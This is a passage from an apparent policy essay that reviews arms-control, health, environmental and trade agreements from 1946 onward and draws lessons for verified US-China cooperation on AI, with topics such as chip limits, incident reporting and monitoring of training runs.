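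Fairer steps probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, describes cables showing that he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, while that programme continued. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the vote had no effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

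Zaidi and Dafoe say that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Worsening relations were one, but the two countries had been allies until the year before, and they later reached agreements when relations were at least as bad and both had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power in 1946 would have made a balanced bargain easier to find.

Part of the idea survived in a weaker form. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to oversee nuclear activities without owning the mines or the material (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

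### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 was the first arms limitation agreement after the Second World War. Twelve governments, including both superpowers, agreed to freeze territorial claims and to ban military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Relations between the superpowers were uneven at the time. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had threatened the Western position in Berlin in November 1958 and then toured the United States in September 1959.

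The Antarctic Treaty gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of Antarctica, according to the text published by the United Nations. The Soviet government refused anything like this at home, but in Antarctica neither side had weapons to hide. The treaty's premise is that keeping arms out of a place is easier than removing them later, as FAS's *Antarctic Treaty* explains. It also helped that neither superpower claimed any territory there, as Time's *Disarming the Penguins* noted in 1959. The final conference took seven weeks, after diplomats had spent more than a year preparing for it.

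Smaller countries strengthened the treaty by pushing for a ban on nuclear explosions. According to *Cold Calculations*, the United States opposed the ban most, because it wanted to keep the option of using such explosions for scientific work. Governments in the southern hemisphere feared for their own populations and pressed the United States until it gave way.

The ban on arms in Antarctica has held, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty copied some of its language almost exactly, according to Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*. An American official told The Christian Science Monitor that unannounced inspections in Antarctica had served arms negotiators as "the simplest of models" (*Treaty Supports International Cooperation*). Agreement is harder where countries have something to lose. In October 2026, governments failed for the tenth year to agree on new marine reserves in the surrounding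 ocean, where some of them want to catch more krill (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). China's Antarctic research stations also now matter to its rivalry with the United States in space (OSW, *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent*, 2026).

For AI, this suggests starting with agreements on uses that no state depends on yet. A government will find it much easier to renounce a weapon it hasn't built than to let inspectors into data centres its economy already depends on.

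### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline needed no inspectors, because either government would notice at once if it received no answer. During the 1967 Middle East war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were only going to help it.

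In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Without visiting the site, experts couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Each side could detect tests above ground from a distance by sampling the air for radioactive dust, and soon by satellite.

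The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The Cuban missile crisis clearly helped bring about the 1963 test ban, since it frightened both leaders and gave each reason to believe the other was frightened too. But the final talks took less than two weeks because diplomats and scientists had been arguing over the subject since 1958 and already knew which tests they could detect. People who expect an AI crisis to produce an agreement should therefore want governments to settle definitions and test methods beforehand, because a frightened government with no draft to sign may speed up its own programme instead.

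### Keeping the bomb from other countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly restricts countries that don't have nuclear weapons. They promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union worked closely on the text while American troops were fighting a Soviet-backed government in Vietnam. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the signing delayed American ratification until the next year.

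About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's nuclear powers have been much less faithful to their own commitment to pursue disarmament than most other members have been to theirs not to acquire nuclear weapons.

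The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it required little of them. Neither wanted West Germany or China's neighbours to have the bomb, and the treaty did not make them give up any warheads. Washington and Beijing may similarly find it easier to keep dangerous AI out of other hands than to restrain themselves. Middle powers would then have good reason to ask for something in return that is more specific than the treaty's promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

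### Smallpox and polio

Medical cooperation continued whether relations were good or bad. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, though the Soviet Union had eliminated it at home by 1936. The Soviet delegation proposed a worldwide eradication programme to the World Health Organization's assembly, which adopted it in 1959. *Smallpox Eradication* reports that little happened for eight years because the programme had few staff and little money. In 1967 the organisation began an intensified programme led by an American, D. A. Henderson.

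The United States at first opposed the effort to eradicate smallpox. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson recalled that the country became involved indirectly, after a trial of an American measles vaccine in what is now Burkina Faso. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine. Expert commissions checked countries for remaining cases before declaring them free of the disease, and in 1980 the World Health Organization announced that smallpox was gone.

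Between 1956 and 1959, the American virologist Albert Sabin developed an oral polio vaccine with Mikhail Chumakov and other Soviet colleagues, who tested it on 10 million children, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, calls such work one of the superpowers' most productive engagements.

The United States and the Soviet Union could both support smallpox vaccination in countries such as India without losing any military advantage. That makes the campaign a good precedent for sharing defences against AI-assisted epidemics, but a poor one for limits on AI itself. Even so, the Soviet Union also turned smallpox into a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States.

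### How scientists carried ideas between governments

In 1957, twenty-two scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers. The meetings became regular and took the village's name. Participants spoke for themselves, not their governments, so they could try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Many also advised officials at home and could tell them afterwards what the other side had found convincing.

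In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer visits by inspectors. By that December, the proposal had reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered to accept three stations. The Americans thought this was too few, so the idea did not lead to a complete test ban.

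Pugwash may have mattered more on missile defence. At a 1964 meeting in India, American participants argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because the other side would build more missiles to get through. Soviet participants were sceptical, and as late as 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told Johnson that defensive weapons were morally better than offensive ones. In 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The American programme had progressed by then, so Soviet leaders also had a more obvious reason to want limits. The scientists probably helped them see why limiting defences could be in their interest, but it is hard to say how much.

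Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to travel or speak. They were less free than their American colleagues, but this control also meant that what they heard reached officials. American and Chinese experts now hold similar unofficial talks on nuclear security, where official work between the two countries has stopped. They met again near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers and helped host the meeting.

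### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, an American defence official publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, partly so that the Soviets would hear of them. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares American decisions about the Soviet Union (later Russia), China and Pakistan to explain why the United States shared such technology in some cases and withheld it in others.

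Americans wanted to prevent accidents in every case, so that wish can't explain the difference. Ding's explanation is that some safety technologies are harder to transfer than others. The early lock was simple enough to describe in a speech. Later locks were built deep into the warhead, so helping another country make one required practical know-how that people mostly pick up by working together. It also risked revealing how the warhead worked. Experts can help without revealing too much only if they know each other well enough to judge what is safe to say.

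American and Russian weapons scientists had built relationships with each other by the 1990s, and the United States helped Russia protect its nuclear weapons and materials. Chinese scientists asked for lock technology in the same decade, when contacts between American and Chinese laboratories were new, and the United States refused. After 2001, it also withheld its locks from Pakistan but helped with simpler security measures.

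These cases are few, and they differ in other ways. Russia was no longer an enemy in the 1990s, so politics may explain part of what Ding attributes to scientists' contacts. Still, his distinction is useful for AI. A form for reporting incidents is like the early lock, since one government can write it down and send it. Protection for model weights or tamper-proof monitoring of chips is more like the later locks. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about helping a rival build stronger products also applies to some training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers.

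RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that discussing incident reporting and risk management with China may be safer than discussing technical matters. It also says that later cooperation may depend on contacts between experts now. These two points are in tension, because officials who discuss only reporting and risk management won't learn how to build a monitoring device together.

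### What détente added

The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis. During détente, by contrast, the superpowers met regularly, and negotiation became routine work for many of their officials. In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Brezhnev received Nixon even though Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships were docked, less than three weeks before the signing.

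The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and they later cut this to one site. The other agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal their own launchers. A standing commission dealt with complaints. The Soviets objected that shelters hid American missile silos from view, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

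SALT I counted launchers but not warheads. The United States had 1,054 silos for land-based missiles, and by the mid-1970s it had put missiles with three warheads each in 550 of them. With one warhead on each of the other 504 missiles, it had 2,154 warheads, more than twice the number of silos, without breaking the agreement. The Soviets did the same with larger missiles. A limit on AI chips would have a similar gap, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, which requires the kind of standing body that détente produced.

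The American and Soviet navies also agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers met every year to review incidents. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz. Engineers had spent three years designing a common docking system, visiting each other's facilities and testing the parts together. To convince the Americans that Soyuz was safe, Soviet engineers disclosed past failures they had kept from the public. The Apollo-Soyuz project is probably the closest precedent for joint safety tests on AI, although neither side had to share the technology of its long-range missiles.

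### The treaty without inspectors

In April 1972, a month before the Moscow summit, the superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969. British and American officials doubted that inspections could work, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

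The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories, and the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed in 1992.

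The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty. In 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The United States could confront the Soviets before the radar was finished, and they later took it down. The Soviet government had signed both treaties within two months, during the best relations of the Cold War, but violations of the ABM Treaty were easier for the other side to see.

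A secret training run is more like Biopreparat than like the radar, because a developer could hide it in an ordinary data centre.

### Why détente ended

The American and Soviet governments understood détente differently. American leaders hoped that trade and arms agreements would make Moscow more restrained elsewhere. Soviet leaders thought détente recognized their equal power and left them free to support revolutions in poorer countries. The Soviet Union backed Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 and in Ethiopia in 1977, while the United States worked to push the Soviets out of the Middle East.

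Détente also lost support in the United States. After Congress tied trade to emigration in the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, Moscow cancelled a trade agreement. This eliminated much of the trade that was supposed to discourage cheating. By 1976 President Ford, under attack from Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, had stopped using the word détente. New Soviet missiles aimed at Europe strained relations further. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a second SALT treaty, restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

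Some cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union continued into the 1980s. The two countries never carried out their plans for another joint space mission, and they let their space agreement lapse in 1982. But both governments largely kept to the limits of the second SALT treaty for years without ratifying it, and their navies continued to meet. In July 1984, eight months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, the two sides agreed to add a fax link to the hotline.

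### The pattern, and where it misleads

The table below sorts the cases by relations between the superpowers. "Thawing" means they were still enemies but had begun to look for agreements.

| Relations | Case | Level of cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Verified restraint | No agreement |
| Hostile | Weapon locks, 1962 | Sharing safety methods | The US shared the basic idea |
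| Hostile | Hotline fax link, 1984 | Warning | Agreed and built |
| Thawing | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Verified restraint | Kept |
| Thawing | Hotline, 1963 | Warning | Used in later crises |
| Thawing | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Verified restraint | Largely kept; tests moved underground |
| Thawing | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Verified restraint, mainly by others | Mostly kept |
| Relaxed | SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Verified restraint | Mostly kept; warheads multiplied |
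| Relaxed | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Restraint without verification | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Relaxed | Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Sharing safety methods | Succeeded, with no second mission |
| All three | Smallpox eradication, 1959–80 | Sharing information and methods | Succeeded |

Hostile powers could agree on the easiest kinds of cooperation even when relations were bad, and good relations were not enough to make an agreement last. The superpowers did not accept verified limits on their own main weapons until 1972, after relations had relaxed and the Soviet Union had caught up. Because those two changes came together, we can't tell from these cases which mattered more.

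The label "thaw" is also partly circular. Historians call 1963 a thaw largely because of the hotline and the test ban, so agreements will tend to fall in periods labeled thaws. Current relations between Washington and Beijing might also look like a thaw in hindsight if the incident channel they agreed on in 2026 leads to further cooperation.

A list of famous agreements also misleads because it leaves out most of the failures. Suppose rivals try ten times to reach an agreement while relations are hostile and succeed twice, then try ten times while relations are relaxed and succeed six times. A book about the eight successes would show that enemies can agree, but its readers might not notice that hostility had cut the chance of success by two thirds. The many actual failures include Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union allow flights over each other's territory,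 and the 1960 Paris summit, which collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. Nobody has a full count of the attempts that never reached a conference.

Two governments also held nearly all the nuclear weapons and owned the programmes that made them. Nixon could promise to build no more silos because no private company was building any. An American president who promised to limit AI would have to make several companies comply and persuade other countries not to let the work move there.

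Satellites could count missile silos. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with breaking the long deadlock over inspections, since they let each side watch the other from outside. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which better monitoring wouldn't remove. Once a country can destroy its attacker even after a surprise attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having.

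## The broad engagement of 1985 to 2016 and how it ended

Between 1985 and 2016, governments destroyed thousands of nuclear missiles, phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and brought China into the world trading system. Soviet weakness explains much of the disarmament. Many of the other agreements succeeded because they gave governments large benefits at low cost, and good institutions then increased those benefits. Since then, the great powers have lost several things that a verified AI agreement would need, including experienced inspectors and the habit of keeping arms control separate from other disputes.

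### Missiles, warheads and chemical weapons

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the economy was stagnating and the armed forces consumed a large share of it. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the superpowers' first agreement to reduce their nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

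As Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and support sites. The Soviet equipment was at 133 sites and the American at 34. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the equipment being destroyed, and each government had to report changes in its numbers within 48 hours. The two sides had to meet common ceilings rather than destroy equal numbers at each step. After 29 months, for example, neither side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry more than 180 warheads, and after three years neither side could have any such missiles. A common ceiling on AI chips would require the United States to give up more than China, as the INF ceilings required more of the Soviet Union, so Washington would need a reason as strong as Gorbachev's to accept one.

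American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could examine large containers leaving the factory without learning how it made everything inside. Monitors at a chip plant could use the same idea, although chips are much smaller than missiles. The Americans had at first demanded inspections almost anywhere, but once the Soviets seemed willing to agree, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States and reduced their demands. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe arose here even though both sides badly wanted a deal.

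After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to dismantle Soviet weapons. Congress approved the first money in December 1991 at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Their programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and remove all the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In 1992 the directors of two American weapons laboratories visited Russia's closed nuclear cities, and scientists from both countries were soon working together to improve the locks, fences and record-keeping that protected nuclear material. Russia had accepted the help because it couldn't afford the work, and in 2012, when it had the money, it announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form.

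The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is a closer precedent for AI because its inspectors visit private companies. A factory may cover equipment or switch off screens to protect trade secrets if it shows its compliance another way. American chemical companies helped design these rules and supported the convention, partly because its members would stop trading certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

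Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. An AI agreement would probably have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European governments with exports to protect resisted international controls. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre stresses that negotiations began when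 both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits after progress on substitutes. The Americans had been asking for a 95% cut and the Europeans for a freeze. At Montreal in September 1987, they settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that the American position followed from simple self-interest. He cites these estimates from the time:

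| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US, in billions of 1985 dollars | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits came mainly from preventing skin cancer. The dollar estimates depend on disputed assumptions, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which produced them, may have wanted the treaty. But no systematic analysis at the time reached the opposite conclusion. By these estimates, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still needed other countries, because acting alone would only have delayed most of the loss.

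Many countries had less to gain, so the protocol gave them other reasons to join. The first was trade. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of refrigerators and other listed products that contained CFCs, and said they would consider banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics.

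South Korea made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to countries that might ban products made with CFCs, and it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. A year later, experts concluded that detecting whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs would cost far more than it was worth, and members dropped the idea of a ban. The threat of one had probably worked even though members could not easily have carried it out. South Korea also had other reasons to join, including access to new technology.

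The trade penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country would save 5 by staying out and earns 20 from exports that members could ban. If members buy a tenth of those exports, it would lose only 2 by staying out, so it doesn't join. Once they buy more than a quarter, it would lose more than 5, so it does better to join, and the loss of its market then raises the penalty for countries still outside. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to outsiders, but only if the main chip producers were already members. A ban on products made with a forbidden AI model would run into the circuit-board problem.

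India and China had huge potential markets and made clear they would not join without money. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million to be added when India and China joined. Rich and poor countries each got seven seats on its executive committee. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply, during which their use could rise. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) nearly doubled and India's almost tripled. But all 142 developing countries had phased out both by 2010, according to the International Science Council.

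The Montreal Protocol's scientific review is the part most worth copying. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that members reconsider the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the atmosphere and available substitutes. A decision to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers binds all members six months later, with no new ratification. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

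One study that the OECD cites estimated that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 without the Montreal Protocol's controls and doubled under its original 1987 limits. Under the tighter limits that members had adopted by 1992, the rise would peak at about 10%. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower a limit on training compute as algorithms improve. But in practice Montreal's members tighten limits by consensus, and an AI treaty with the same practice might let the United States or China block any change.

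Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air, a method that cannot detect a hidden AI training run. In 2018 American researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

The protocol still works, though with less money. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–29, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new package adequate, but its *OEWG48* (2026) reported a July expert estimate that $1.2–1.7 billion was needed. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates complained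 the sum was too small. Members also failed to agree on new monitoring stations, although some had earlier warned against relying on "just one country", the United States, to monitor the atmosphere.

### Trade, space and the human genome

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with a stronger court system than the trade agreement it replaced. A country that lost a case could no longer block the ruling on its own, and a seven-member appeals body made the final decision. China joined in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiation. In 2014 it lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals it has since used to put pressure on Washington. It dropped its export quotas the next year. So a trade court could sometimes get a great power to change its policy on an important technology.

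The International Space Station has had a crew continuously since November 2000. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile governments. Russian equipment has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels provide most of its electricity. This mutual dependence helped the project survive Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. A shared AI test centre might last longer if each government supplied something that the other couldn't quickly replace. China never joined the station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working with the Chinese government without special approval, and China has built its own station.

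The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, shows why scientists value openness and why governments later came to worry about it. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China divided the work of reading human DNA and aimed to publish new sequences within a day. The Chinese laboratories read about 1% of the genome. One of them, BGI, later became one of the world's largest sequencing companies, and the United States has put several of its units on a trade blacklist.

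### What AI gained from engagement

In January 1979 President Carter and Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, signed an agreement on science and technology. It gave government agencies a framework for joint research, with terms for sharing results, and helped make it possible for Chinese students to attend American universities. One joint health project in the 1990s followed about 250,000 Chinese women and showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

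AI benefited mainly through people and companies. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four researchers there published ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks. Such networks pass a picture through many layers of calculation. Researchers had expected more layers to improve results, but beyond a certain number, adding layers made the networks worse, even on the pictures used to train them.

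The Beijing team added shortcuts. In an ordinary network, a group of layers turns its input *x* into a completely new output. In ResNet, the group calculates only a correction, *F*(*x*), and the network adds it to the input:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

If a group can't improve on its input, training can push *F*(*x*) towards zero so that the input passes through unchanged. The shortcuts also help information about errors travel backwards through the network during training. If each of 50 groups passed back only 90% of that information, about 0.5% would reach the start of the network. With shortcuts, part of it can skip the groups. The team trained a 152-layer network that won the leading image-recognition contest of 2015, and today's large language models use the same kind of shortcut.

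A fair criticism of these exchanges is that they did far more for AI's capabilities than for its safety. Many American and Chinese researchers came to know each other, but the exchanges produced no joint system for testing dangerous models. Critics can also point out that former employees of the laboratory went on to lead Chinese AI companies, but this criticism is weaker because the team published its design, so American developers could use it at once.

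### The cyber accord and the Paris Agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement didn't restrict ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions before Xi's visit, so pressure may have helped produce this narrow promise.

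Private security companies then monitored compliance informally. One of them, FireEye, found that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in 2014, before the accord. Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may also have contributed to the decline. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. For AI, the accord is encouraging because it shows that two rivals can quickly agree on a specific prohibition, but it offers little evidence that they will keep to it.

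The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted that December, was much broader and looser. Each country sets its own target for reducing greenhouse gases, reports on its progress and faces no penalty for missing the target. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, down from over 4°C in some projections made before the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power also contributed to this drop. The United States left the agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

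The economist Scott Barrett thinks the Paris Agreement's main flaw is that a country can benefit from others' cuts without making its own, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he proposed separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments did something like this in 2016, when they used the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world HFC production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments might also make more progress on AI with separate agreements on issues such as testing models for biological weapons risks and stolen model weights than with one treaty on everything.

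### Two failures from the same years

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Chemical inspections had been easier to accept because a useful chemical arsenal takes large quantities and big plants, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ. AI falls between the two, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre but the finished model fits on a few disks that a thief can carry away.

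The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it and several haven't, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI agreement would need the United States and China, but it would be unwise to let dozens of other governments hold it up too. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations operate anyway and detected all six North Korean tests, so governments don't need to wait for an AI treaty before building the means to verify compliance.

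### Why so many agreements succeeded

Soviet weakness explains the arms cuts well. It helps explain why Gorbachev was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Reagan, and why Russia accepted American money and visitors. But the Soviet economy had been slowing for years before 1985, and Gorbachev's predecessors had responded by walking out of talks. Weakness led to agreements only once a leader decided that confrontation cost too much. It also explains little of the cooperation on protecting the ozone layer or sequencing the human genome.

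American dominance alone does not explain the period's cooperation, because it made American consent more important but not more likely. Sunstein does note that the most powerful states can often provide benefits to everyone, and access to rich countries' markets made Montreal's trade threat so effective. But the United States was at the height of its power when it rejected the test ban, the biological weapons protocol and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

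A better explanation is that countries cooperated when they could gain a lot and give up little. Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, which prominent studies suggested would cost the United States far more than it gained. Genome research also gave each country a great deal without threatening its security. The nuclear test ban is an exception. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and would have given up fairly little, yet the Senate rejected the treaty, partly because of a partisan fight.

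Institutions helped most after governments had reached a deal. DuPont's substitutes and the ozone hole would probably have led to some kind of deal in 1987 whatever the institutions were like, but without regular scientific reviews and a quick way to tighten limits, members might have stopped at a 50% cut. This fits Keohane's view that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. It also means that, for those who want an AI agreement, a modest one is worth accepting if it has a good procedure for revising it.

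China today is not weak in the way the Soviet Union was, and neither government thinks it could slow AI without giving up a lot. This is another reason to favour steps that require little sacrifice, such as incident warnings and tests for biological weapons risks. AI companies might also support limits more readily if, like DuPont, they had a safer product to sell instead.

### The end of scientific openness and trade rulings

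In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Prosecutors dropped the case against one of them, Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. The department ended the heavily criticised initiative in 2022. Gallo and colleagues describe the initiative as part of a deliberate cooling of research ties with China. The number of joint AI papers kept growing through 2021, but researchers who remember the arrests may hesitate to advise a Chinese laboratory on safety.

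The 1979 science agreement between the United States and China lapsed in August 2024. That December the two governments renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research, excluding AI and other sensitive technologies. American and Chinese government laboratories that wanted to test chip-monitoring devices together would therefore have to negotiate separate terms. This is a loss for an AI agreement, but the governments could make up for it with a short annex on safety and verification.

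The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A country that loses a case can now appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but the United States says the WTO cannot judge national security matters. An AI agreement could include its own dispute panel and so would not need the appeals body. Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol would be more vulnerable, since nobody could give a final ruling on whether they broke trade law.

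### The end of nuclear arms control

Arms control began to break down while engagement was still widening elsewhere. NTI's *U.S.-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) records that the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007.

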